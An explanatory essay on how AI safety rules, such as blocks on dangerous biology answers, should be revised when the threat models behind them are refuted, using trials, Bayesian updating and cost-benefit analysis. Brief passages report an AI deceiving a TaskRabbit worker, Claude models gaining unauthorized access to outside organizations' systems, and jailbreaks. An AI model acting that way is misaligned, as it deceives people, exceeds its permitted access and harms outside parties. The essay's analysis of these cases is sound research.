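# Revising AI safety policies after the threat model behind them is refuted

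## What does it mean for an AI safety policy to rest on a threat model?

An AI safety policy is a rule meant to prevent harm by limiting what an AI developer, an AI model or the model's users may do. For example, some companies promise to hold back a model above a certain level of ability until their security improves. Some chatbots refuse to answer questions about growing dangerous viruses. California requires large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk.

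Many AI safety policies address disasters that have not happened. The people who write them cannot count past accidents, as a road-safety agency can, so they rely on a threat model, which is a stated expectation that a certain kind of person, or perhaps the AI system itself, could cause a certain harm in a certain way. If the threat model turns out to be wrong, someone must decide what to do with the policy. That decision depends on which part of the threat model was wrong and what other reasons support the policy.

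### A chain of claims

A threat model is a stated account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with what capability, and how bad the harm would be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines it more briefly in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) as "plausible pathways" to catastrophic harm. The longer definition is useful because it splits a threat model into claims that researchers can check one at a time. A rule based on a threat model also depends on the claim that its restriction would hinder the harm.

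The usual example concerns biological weapons. A novice could use a chatbot to make one, so the developer blocks the chatbot's answers on dangerous biology. In full, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Actor: somebody wants to cause mass casualties and lacks the training. In Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep experience in the field. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, assume little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
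2. Capability: the chatbot can stand in for an expert adviser, answering follow-up questions and spotting mistakes. It also lets the novice do more than he could with the other tools available, such as search engines and textbooks. That difference is called uplift.
3. Pathway: with this help the novice completes every stage of an attack. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, list eight stages for chemical and biological weapons, which run from choosing an agent and a target, through production and deployment, to evading defences.
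4. Harm: the attack is bad enough to justify restricting everyone who asks about the subject. Gupta and colleagues set the floor at 100 casualties. Carnegie Endowment leaves the level open and offers COVID-19 as one reference point.
5. Safeguard: blocking the answers stops the novice, or costs him so much time that he gives up. Clymer and colleagues model this by comparing how long an attempt would take, including the time spent getting around the safeguards, with how long a novice would be willing to keep trying.

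Some of these claims depend on facts outside AI. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that tight enough controls on DNA synthesis (making genetic material to order) might make such weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. If so, the pathway would fail no matter how capable the chatbot became.

The implications of a failure also depend on where it occurs. If the chatbot gives novices no uplift, this particular danger does not exist, but if the block does not work, the danger remains and the rule does not reduce it. That second case supports improving the rule at least as much as dropping it, and it is plausible. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that safeguards did little to hinder novices on computer-based biology tasks, while access to the models raised their scores, often to expert level.

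Researchers disagree about how much of the pathway an AI tool must affect before it adds real risk. Some hold that it must be able to affect the whole pathway on its own. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a model for designing proteins, relies on the opposite view, from earlier work by Sandberg and Nelson, that easing several steps raises the chance of success because it effectively shortens the pathway. The paper estimates that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps, and describes this judgement as subjective.

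As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an attack has seven independent steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each. He succeeds about 0.8 percent of the time. If AI raises his chance to 80 percent at four of the steps, he succeeds about 5 percent of the time. If a study then shows that AI doesn't help with one of those four, his chance is still about 3 percent. Showing that AI is useless at one step therefore isn't enough by itself to refute the threat model. Researchers would have to show that some step stays practically out of reach even with the AI's help, or that the help makes no material difference to the chain as a whole.

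### The kinds of rule

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and METR's comparison covers twelve of them. The most common threats in these policies are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

Much of the restricting happens in software. A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that blocks or reroutes requests it judges dangerous. Access limits set who may use a model and on what terms. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe runs classifiers on questions and answers, checks customers' identities and bans accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards.

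Governments also set AI safety policy, through statutes and orders. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. An order is narrower and usually quicker, because a government uses it to tell a particular company what it may do with a particular model. For example, the US government restricted two Claude models made by the developer Anthropic, then reversed its decision.

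### Conditions and precautions

Many company rules are if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay release, or even further development, until they are. The Carnegie Endowment argues that people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who expect them never to arrive can both accept such a commitment, since the second group expects it to require little beyond testing.

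The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a framework or law requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind's method, which METR quotes, derives these thresholds from a threat model. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets the threshold at the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. If a path is refuted, the threshold based on it no longer marks the point at which a model could cause that harm.

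Suppose a new model does badly on biology tests and falls well short of the threshold. Under a rule of this form, the protections do not apply, and the commitment has worked as intended. The result is easy to misread as refuting the threat model, but it does not, because the threat model is about what would happen if a model did have the ability.

A threshold can also become outdated if it compares models with a fixed baseline. Version 2 of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. A model could cross that threshold and still add nothing to what rival chatbots already offer. Its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing technology, would then be close to zero. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules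 after the Hugging Face breach*.

A precautionary measure is a restriction that someone adopts against a danger they have neither ruled out nor shown to be real. Anthropic (2026) describes its biological safeguards in these terms. Its models had begun passing most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the safeguards anyway.

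### Rules with several reasons, and rules with none on record

One rule can address several threat models. Strong security for model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, is one example, since a thief might use stolen weights to plan a cyberattack or a biological attack. Classifiers can also address more than one threat. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the protections against people with basic technical training who want known weapons are also the minimum against well-funded teams that want new weapons and cannot recruit a world-class specialist. If the first group were proven to gain nothing from the chatbot, Anthropic might block different questions or exempt different users, but the threat from the second group would still justify blocking some questions.

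A safety measure is also harder to judge when it is one of several layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes alignment work on the model, sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment), blocking and monitoring as parts of one defence. Each layer is meant partly to catch what the others miss, so a layer may appear to do nothing only because the others are working well.

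Having many reasons for a rule can also keep a bad rule in place. If the first reason fails, a defender can switch to a second that nobody has examined. The second reason may be sound, but it needs its own chain of claims and evidence.

Other rules never had a documented causal chain, or had one too vague to test. Three of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison (Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's) contain no capability thresholds. Meta does better by tying its thresholds to whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for not identifying the individual steps of each pathway more precisely.

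At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as eight numbered claims, including the claim that its threat modelling is sufficient. Critics can therefore dispute a specific claim. When a policy's threat model is unstated, they first have to guess what it is, and the policy's defenders can always reply that the guess was wrong.

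### Five grounds for revision

People change safety rules for different reasons, and the reason they announce may not be the real one. The ground for revision is the real reason. The table applies each of the five grounds to the rule that blocks biology answers.

| Ground | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | Evidence shows that a step the threat model depends on does not hold | Large trials show that novices with the chatbot still cannot get through production |
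| Unsupported | The evidence for the threat model has failed or was never there, though the claim may still be true | The only study behind the block turns out to have had no comparison group |
| Outdated | The rule or its threat model no longer fits current models or conditions | The block covers typed questions, and the model can now run laboratory software by itself |
| Met by another safeguard | A different measure now prevents the same harm | DNA synthesis companies screen every order, and the novice cannot get the material |
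| Abandoned for cost or competition | The rule-maker gives up the rule although the threat model still stands | Customers leave for a rival with no block, and the company drops its own |

An outdated rule may need to be tightened rather than removed, as in the example. Real revisions are also hard to classify. When Anthropic (2026) changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, it explained only that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". That could mean the old threat model was wrong, or just the old wording. For its larger rewrite that February, Anthropic cited reasons other than a refutation: ambiguous evidence, an anti-regulatory political climate and requirements too hard to meet alone.

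People most easily confuse "refuted" with "unsupported". A developer who knows that novices gain nothing from a chatbot can drop the block without exposing anyone to that threat. But if he has only learned that the old study was bad, he knows no more about novices than before anyone ran it. He still has to decide whether to keep the block by weighing its downsides against the likelihood of an attack and the harm it would do.

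A report can present an inconclusive result as evidence of no uplift. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which the developers of Beam, an AI model, had novices plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus with either Beam or a rival model. Citing the small sample and a significant outlier, the report says the developers could "only conclude" that neither model gives novices material uplift. But those limitations are reasons to be unsure whether uplift exists. The report is more careful about scope, warning that a result from one pathogen may not carry over to other threat models.

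This difference matters even more for precautionary measures. Whoever adopts one already accepts that the danger is unproven, so a later finding that it is still unproven is no reason to repeal the measure. Evidence that the danger is absent would be a reason, but it may never arrive. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that anyone will ever fully rule out a dangerous capability in a given model, and Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time its long studies finished. If only refutation can end a precautionary measure, some will be permanent, however burdensome they are, but if lack of support is enough, developers could have dropped nearly all of them on the day they adopted them.

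Someone revising a rule under these conditions can mistakenly keep a restriction that protects nobody, so that a biologist with a harmless question continues to be refused. They can also remove a restriction that was needed and discover the mistake through an attack.

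## What evidence can refute a threat model?

People who want to drop a rule rarely have evidence that plainly refutes its threat model. They may instead have an experiment that failed to find the predicted effect, a critique that discredited the study behind the alarm, years without an attack, or a finding that older tools offer the same capability. How much such evidence proves depends on what else could explain it.

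### A trial that found no significant effect

Researchers can test part of the biology threat model directly by putting novices in a laboratory and giving only some of them a chatbot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

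Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus commonly used in laboratories, and measuring RNA. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The chatbots were leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety classifiers.

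The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with chatbots did so (5.2 percent), as did five people without them (6.6 percent). This is a null result, meaning the study found no statistically significant effect. It is also fragile, because so few people succeeded that two more successes among the chatbot users would have put them ahead.

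Other measurements suggest that the chatbots helped a little. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The chatbot group also succeeded about six days sooner and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. Under the model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62, so the chatbots could have moderately hindered novices or more than doubled their success rate. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

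The trial was also less sensitive than its designers intended. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues had planned for 90 percent power, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group would finish the central tasks, but hardly anyone did. From the internet group's actual completion rate, they calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

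The results are strong evidence against one version of the threat model, in which a mid-2025 chatbot enables a typical novice to do this work within eight weeks. About 95 percent of participants with chatbots failed. However, the results do not rule out a modest uplift, and they provide little evidence about unusually gifted or persistent people, who matter because an attack needs only one success. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. This made the work easier than a real attempt, but it also meant that the trial could not show whether chatbots help with those steps.

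Even so, the trial was a better test than its predecessors. In 2024 RAND, a research organization, and OpenAI each published a study of whether language models help people find the information needed for a biological attack. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that neither study found a significant increase over the internet alone. Both studies looked at text-based work such as planning and finding information, so they could not show whether anyone would succeed in the laboratory. Gains on computer-based work also may not carry over to the laboratory. Chatbots give novices large gains on computer-based biology tasks, but those gains did not appear in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

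### How much a null result should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why power matters. In an example with invented numbers, an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a chatbot gives novices a dangerous amount of uplift. Researchers then run a trial with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, which is the chance of finding an effect when there is none, and they find no effect.

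Imagine 1,000 cases like this one. The uplift is real in 300 of them, and the trial misses it in 60. In the other 700 there is no uplift, and the trial correctly finds nothing in 665. That makes 725 null results, and the uplift is real in 60 of those, or about 8 percent. The official should therefore lower his estimate from 30 percent to 8 percent. As a formula:

probability after a null result = prior × (1 − power) ÷ [prior × (1 − power) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

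If the trial has only 30 percent power, it misses 210 of the 300 real cases. The uplift is then real in 24 percent of the 875 null results. The official has learned very little, even though the headline would still be "no significant effect".

If a second, independent trial with 80 percent power also finds no effect, the official's estimate falls from 8 percent to about 2 percent. Independent here means that one trial could detect an effect the other missed. If both use the same outdated chatbot, or both recruit people who are bad at using chatbots, the second may miss a real effect for the same reason as the first.

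If an official starts with a 30 percent belief that chatbots double a novice's odds, applying the same formula to the power figures that Hong and colleagues reported lowers his belief to about 22 percent. If he starts with a 30 percent belief that chatbots triple the odds, he ends at about 11 percent. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and fairly good evidence against a tripling. Whether that is enough to refute a threat model depends on how much uplift the threat model assumes, which is one reason to state the amount before running the experiment.

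### Why null results expire

A null result about a chatbot applies to the version the researchers tested. Hong and colleagues had to add new models during their trial because OpenAI and Anthropic released them in August 2025. The paper came out six months after the last session, and by then it described what novices could do with an earlier generation of AI. The researchers warned against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

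Anthropic reported in February 2026 that an extensive laboratory trial it had supported had left the biology evidence ambiguous, partly because of the same problem. It added that its own uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act. Later that year, the company found that a newer model, Fable 5, could give significant biological uplift, and a null result from an older model cannot contradict that finding.

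A test can also miss abilities that the model already has. Novices are often bad at elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the chatbot group never uploaded an image. Participants who used the chatbot more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less, which suggests that more time with it would not have been enough. Hong and colleagues think people may need more prompting skill than they gained from a four-hour introduction and eight weeks of practice. If so, the same models could be more useful to an attacker who has that skill.

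Unskilled users are the right people to test when a threat model is about novices, but the public will probably get better at using chatbots, so a null result may not hold for long. One partial solution is to test people who are more capable than the attacker in the threat model. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar test of safeguards, in which the people trying to get past the safeguards must be more competent, on average, than the novices they represent. If capable users with unrestricted models gained nothing, a null result for novices would be easier to believe and would probably hold for longer.

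Refutations also last longer when they rest on something other than the limits of current AI, such as tight controls on DNA synthesis. Those that rest on the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work are less secure. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because people learn laboratory technique more easily by watching than by reading. But Hong and colleagues say that easier interfaces and tools that automate laboratory work could change the result.

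An expired null result leaves the question open for the new model, but it is not evidence of danger. The old result is still useful for setting a starting estimate, and a developer can ask which of the earlier obstacles the new model might have removed. In the 2025 trial, for example, the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so researchers could check the new model for those errors first, without repeating the full eight-week trial.

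### When the original evidence fails

Studies that report a danger can be as weak as studies that find none. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) claimed that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals typically lock a victim's data and demand payment. Researchers at MIT's Sloan School of Management wrote the working paper with staff of Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor.

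The figure came from a list of 2,811 attacks in 2023 and 2024. Siegel and colleagues labelled eight criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups, without establishing that AI had played a part in each one. For four of the eight, including the two largest, the paper's table cited advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). If those four labels are wrong, the AI-enabled share falls from 81 percent to about 20 percent.

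After security researchers ridiculed the paper, MIT Sloan took it down. Press coverage such as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* called this a forced withdrawal. The school used milder wording in an editor's note on Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on its website, where it said it had removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". Siegel replied to the critics that the paper's main points were that criminals' use of AI in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare now. These claims are much more modest than the one in the paper's summary, and they could hold even without the 80 percent figure.

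Because the count was bad, the true share is unknown and the claim is unsupported. One of the critics, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, also offered evidence against the claim. He pointed out that incident response companies keep tracing break-ins to familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and devices without security updates (quoted in Pixel Envy, *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). That makes it unlikely that AI drove most attacks at the time, although records of how criminals got in do not show everything they did afterwards. By July 2026, some extortion groups were using AI to gain leverage in negotiations with victims (Uren, 2026, *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations*). A company that had adopted a rule because of the 80 percent figure would have needed a new reason to keep it, but could not have concluded that criminals had no use for AI.

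Researchers have had a similar but more careful dispute over scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those attempts looked successful until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted the signs made by his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

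Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, lack proper comparison groups, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerate their results. In the widely repeated story of GPT-4 hiring a TaskRabbit worker and lying to him to get past a test meant to block bots, a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the web browsing. In another study, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told it to, which Summerfield and colleagues say might only show that models follow instructions.

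"Lessons from a Chimp: AI 'Scheming' and the Quest for Ape Language" does not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and it credits some studies with good controls. It responds to the objection that a single example is enough when the worst case is terrible by arguing that researchers still need to know whether the behaviour is repeatable or a fluke. It concedes that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do, so waiting for every possible control could make a study too late to be useful.

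Another objection is that people should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the stakes should not affect how researchers judge the evidence. This seems right, but a developer who agrees that the evidence is poor can still restrict a model as a precaution, as long as they do not present the restriction as a response to a proven danger.

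Events in 2026 show the risk of treating criticism of the evidence for a threat model as a refutation of it. CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank, recounts an Anthropic report that Claude models had reached the live internet from a test environment and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic attributed this to the models treating the real systems as part of a simulated exercise. The incidents show that AI agents can take harmful actions that nobody authorized, but if Anthropic is right, they do not demonstrate scheming, which requires covert pursuit of an unintended goal. A developer that relaxed its controls on agents after reading *Lessons from a Chimp* in 2025 would have removed protection against a danger that the paper did not disprove.

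### When the predicted harm does not happen

Critics of a safety rule often point out that the disaster it was meant to prevent has not occurred. If the disaster is rare, its absence is weak evidence against the threat model, even when no safeguard was in place. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a threat model predicts a 5 percent chance of an attack each year. If the model is correct, the chance of three years without an attack is still 86 percent. An official who initially thought the model was 30 percent likely to be correct should still think it about 27 percent likely after those three years.

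The absence of a predicted harm is stronger evidence against a threat model when the harm should be frequent and easy to see. If a threat model predicts a visible attack every month, and nobody has a safeguard against it, three years without an attack would practically refute the model. A threat model that gives no rate or date can't be tested this way, because its supporters can always say that the attack is still coming.

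The absence of attacks is harder to interpret when a safeguard is in place. If a developer has blocked dangerous biology answers for three years and no attack has followed, the block may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. To find out which, researchers need to know what would have happened without the block.

Clymer and colleagues propose a method that could help. A developer estimates the risk of an attack in three situations: with no AI assistant, with an assistant that has no safeguards, and with the same assistant with safeguards. If the unprotected assistant adds almost nothing to the risk, novices gain no meaningful uplift and the block isn't needed for that threat model. If the unprotected assistant adds a lot of risk and the protected one adds little, the threat is real and the safeguards are working. If both add a lot, the threat is real and the safeguards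 are failing. The results are estimates, based partly on expert surveys, but they at least cover the situation that can't be observed in the public record.

Hong and colleagues' trial covers part of this comparison. Its chatbots ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain why most participants failed. A third group using the same chatbots with classifiers on would have shown how much difference the classifiers made. This design would measure help with laboratory tasks, and researchers would still have to judge what the results implied for real attacks.

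Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer a rougher comparison. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can remove these models' safeguards and that developers cannot recall copies or routinely monitor their use. If an open model were as good at the dangerous task as a protected one, and people had used it widely for years without the predicted harm, the protected model's safeguards would be a less convincing explanation for the absence of harm. But without routine monitoring, failed attempts could easily go unnoticed.

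A developer's own logs can provide evidence earlier than attacks do. Many serious attempts to get past a classifier would suggest that the people described in the threat model exist. A lack of such attempts is harder to interpret, because attackers who know about the classifier may go elsewhere.

### When other tools already offer the capability

A restriction may be pointless because people can already do the same thing without the restricted model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore analyse open-weight models by their marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. They ask researchers to start by specifying the attacker and the method of attack. Researchers should then describe the risk and defences that existed before the model, show how much risk the model adds, consider how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state their assumptions.

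When Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six of the analyses incomplete. The study of biological weapons, for instance, gave no evidence of marginal risk. They add that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot show by itself that open models increase the danger. The threat models in those studies were therefore unsupported rather than refuted.

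The method can also show that a model does add risk. People made fake sexual images of others with Photoshop and earlier software long before modern AI. Kapoor and colleagues still found a considerable marginal risk, because users can adapt open image models to depict a specific person and run them on an ordinary phone or laptop. The new tools made it much easier for people without any skill to produce these images. Analysts who check only whether older tools could do something will miss changes in cost, speed and the number of people who can do it.

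In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about software that automatically finds security flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use AI as well, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They explicitly assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By September 2026, CAPSS was listing the discovery of vulnerabilities among the tasks that AI could automate in large-scale attacks. Like null results in a laboratory, findings of low marginal risk can become outdated as models improve.

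Whether a chatbot adds danger can depend on the baseline, since it may be far more useful than a search engine but no more useful than a rival chatbot. Testers compared Fable 5 with other models when they studied a jailbreak of it in 2026. If the rival will remain freely available, restricting only one chatbot may achieve very little, but the danger could still be real, and restricting both might prevent it. Two companies could each defend an unprotected chatbot by correctly saying that it adds almost no danger beyond the other's.

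Small additions to risk can also accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" problem, in which each release looks acceptable next to the one before it. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10 percent over its predecessor, the risk after the tenth is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. The report's remedy is to decide first how much total risk is tolerable, then compare each addition with that fixed level.

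## When is removing the rule the right decision?

If evidence refutes a threat model and the rule has no other purpose, the rule should go. More often, the threat model has become less likely but remains possible. Whoever is responsible for the rule then has to compare the harm it might still prevent with the drawbacks of keeping it.

### Comparing the benefit with the cost

A simple test is to keep a restriction as long as

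p × L × e > C

Here p is the probability that the threat model is true, L is the expected yearly loss if it is true and there is no rule, and e is the share of that loss that the rule prevents. C is the yearly cost of the rule, including the developer's expenses and the cost to people whose harmless questions go unanswered.

In an invented example, L is $10 billion for the threat model about novices and biological weapons. This is an average, so it could mean a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack that does $1 trillion of damage. The developer's full rule blocks most questions about dangerous biology, prevents half of the loss and costs $300 million a year. A narrower rule would block only questions about producing and spreading a weapon, prevent a quarter of the loss and cost $75 million a year.

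The narrower rule passes the test if p is above 3 percent, and the full rule passes if p is above 6 percent. However, the full rule can pass and still be the worse choice, because it costs $225 million more than the narrower rule to prevent another quarter of the loss, which is worthwhile only if p is above 9 percent. The developer should therefore keep the full rule if p is above 9 percent, use the narrower one if p is between 3 and 9 percent, and have no rule if p is below 3 percent.

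In the earlier example, two strong null results lowered an official's estimate from 30 percent to 8 percent and then to about 2 percent. The table shows each rule's expected yearly benefit minus its cost at those three estimates.

| Probability that the threat model is true | Full rule | Narrower rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent, before any trial | $1,200 million | $675 million | Full rule |
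| 8 percent, after one null result | $100 million | $125 million | Narrower rule |
| 2 percent, after two null results | −$200 million | −$25 million | No rule |

One strong null result supports narrowing the rule, and a second supports removing it. When the estimate is 8 percent, the full rule's benefits still outweigh its burdens, but narrowing it is better, and a review that considered only keeping or removing the rule would miss that option. The weaker trial in that example left the estimate at 24 percent, where the full rule is still the best choice.

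Discrediting the evidence for a threat model may not justify changing the rule. Suppose a study persuaded the official to raise his estimate that the threat model is correct from 10 percent to 30 percent. If the study turns out to be worthless, he should return to 10 percent, and at that probability the full rule is still slightly better than the narrower one.

Removing the rule can also be right when the threat model is as likely to be correct as before. If p is still 30 percent but DNA synthesis companies start screening orders and stop 95 percent of attacks, the remaining loss is $500 million a year. Neither version of the rule is then worth keeping, because the full rule would cost $300 million to prevent an expected $75 million of harm, and the narrower rule would cost $75 million to prevent about $38 million.

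If a rule addresses several threat models, the developer should add up the harm it prevents under each of them. At 2 percent, the narrower rule costs $25 million more than the harm it prevents. If it also prevented an expected $50 million of harm from well-funded teams of experts, it would be worth keeping.

A company that counts only its own gains and losses can reach a different answer from this test. It loses money when customers leave for a rival without the rule, but most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people. The company may therefore profit from removing a rule that is worth keeping for society as a whole.

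### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The yearly comparison leaves out whether anyone could restore the rule if removing it proves to be a mistake. A developer that loosens a safety classifier can tighten it again if the danger turns out to be real, but a developer that releases a model's weights cannot take back the copies.

Suppose p is 2 percent and a study due in a year will settle whether the threat model is true. One developer is considering loosening its classifier, and another is considering releasing its weights. For simplicity, suppose each restriction costs $300 million a year and prevents half of the $10 billion loss, and neither has a narrower version. This table gives the expected gain to society over ten years, compared with keeping the restriction throughout and without discounting later years.

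| Decision | Remove the restriction now | Wait for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening the classifier | $2,846 million | $2,646 million |
| Releasing the weights | $2,000 million | $2,646 million |

Waiting gives up the first year's gain to avoid a possible mistake. That isn't worthwhile with the classifier, because the developer can restore the restriction if the study finds a danger. With the weights, a mistake would cost $5 billion a year for the rest of the decade. The developer with the classifier should remove its rule now and the one with the weights should wait, even though p, L, e and C are the same for both.

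Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. That benefit depends on the information arriving. If nobody were running the study, waiting a year to release the weights would reduce the expected gain from $2,000 million to $1,800 million. A developer that keeps a rule "until the evidence improves" should therefore be able to say what evidence it expects and when.

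Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay adopting a rule. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policies often involve sunk costs, such as pollution-control equipment that a power company cannot resell. These costs favour waiting. Pollution may also do permanent damage, which favours acting early, so the overall effect depends on the case.

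In Pindyck's simplest model, the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably and none of the policy's cost can be recovered. Uncertainty then raises the level of harm at which a government should act to γ/(γ − 1) times the level an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require. If the harm has no trend up or down, γ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²), where r is the discount rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the harm. With an illustrative discount rate of 4 percent and volatility of 20 percent, γ is 2, so the harm must be twice as large as the ordinary analysis would require.

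Similar reasoning applies to removing a rule. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled firms deciding whether to enter or leave a market when prices move at random. A firm should enter only when the price is well above its running costs, and leave only when the price is well below them. Between those prices it should stay as it is, and the gap is significant even if the sunk costs of switching are small. Dixit (1992) uses the value of waiting for information to explain why firms stay in business for long periods while losing money.

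AI developers face switching costs too. The narrower rule in the example breaks even at 3 percent, but a developer without it might reasonably wait until p reached 5 percent to build it, while one that already had it might keep it until p fell to 1 percent. Two careful companies could therefore read the same evidence and have different rules. If the rule would be expensive to restore, 2 percent may not be low enough to justify removing it.

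The effort and expense of restoring a safeguard later, such as by retraining a classifier or passing a law again, are reasons to keep it, but the money already spent on it is not. A developer can make removal less risky by switching the classifier off while continuing to maintain it. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly that governments should keep their options open because they know so little about what transformative AI will be able to do. By that reasoning, a government might repeal a restriction but keep the office that tests models, which it would need to notice if the repeal was a mistake.

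### When people disagree about the numbers

The example assumes that p and L are known, but people disagree enormously about both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues against basing policy on such estimates, and their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) develops the argument. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from a precise model of the game. Neither method works for AI catastrophes, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction prevents either, and the restriction may even increase the risk.

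This is a good reason not to treat the result as precise, but someone still has to decide. An official who keeps the full rule is acting as if p were above 9 percent, whether or not he writes down a number. He can instead compare the available estimates with the break-even points. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if all the credible estimates are between 10 and 40 percent, but the formula can't settle it if they range from 0.1 to 40 percent. The objection applies equally to removing the rule, since someone who wants to do that cannot show that p has fallen below 3 percent.

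If L is very large, more trials of the same kind might never justify removing the rule. If the expected loss were $1 trillion a year instead of $10 billion, the narrower rule would be worth keeping at any p above 0.03 percent. Starting from 30 percent, it would take five strong and independent null results to get below that threshold, rather than the two needed in the $10 billion case. But real trials are never fully independent, and the chance that all five share some flaw is probably higher than 0.03 percent.

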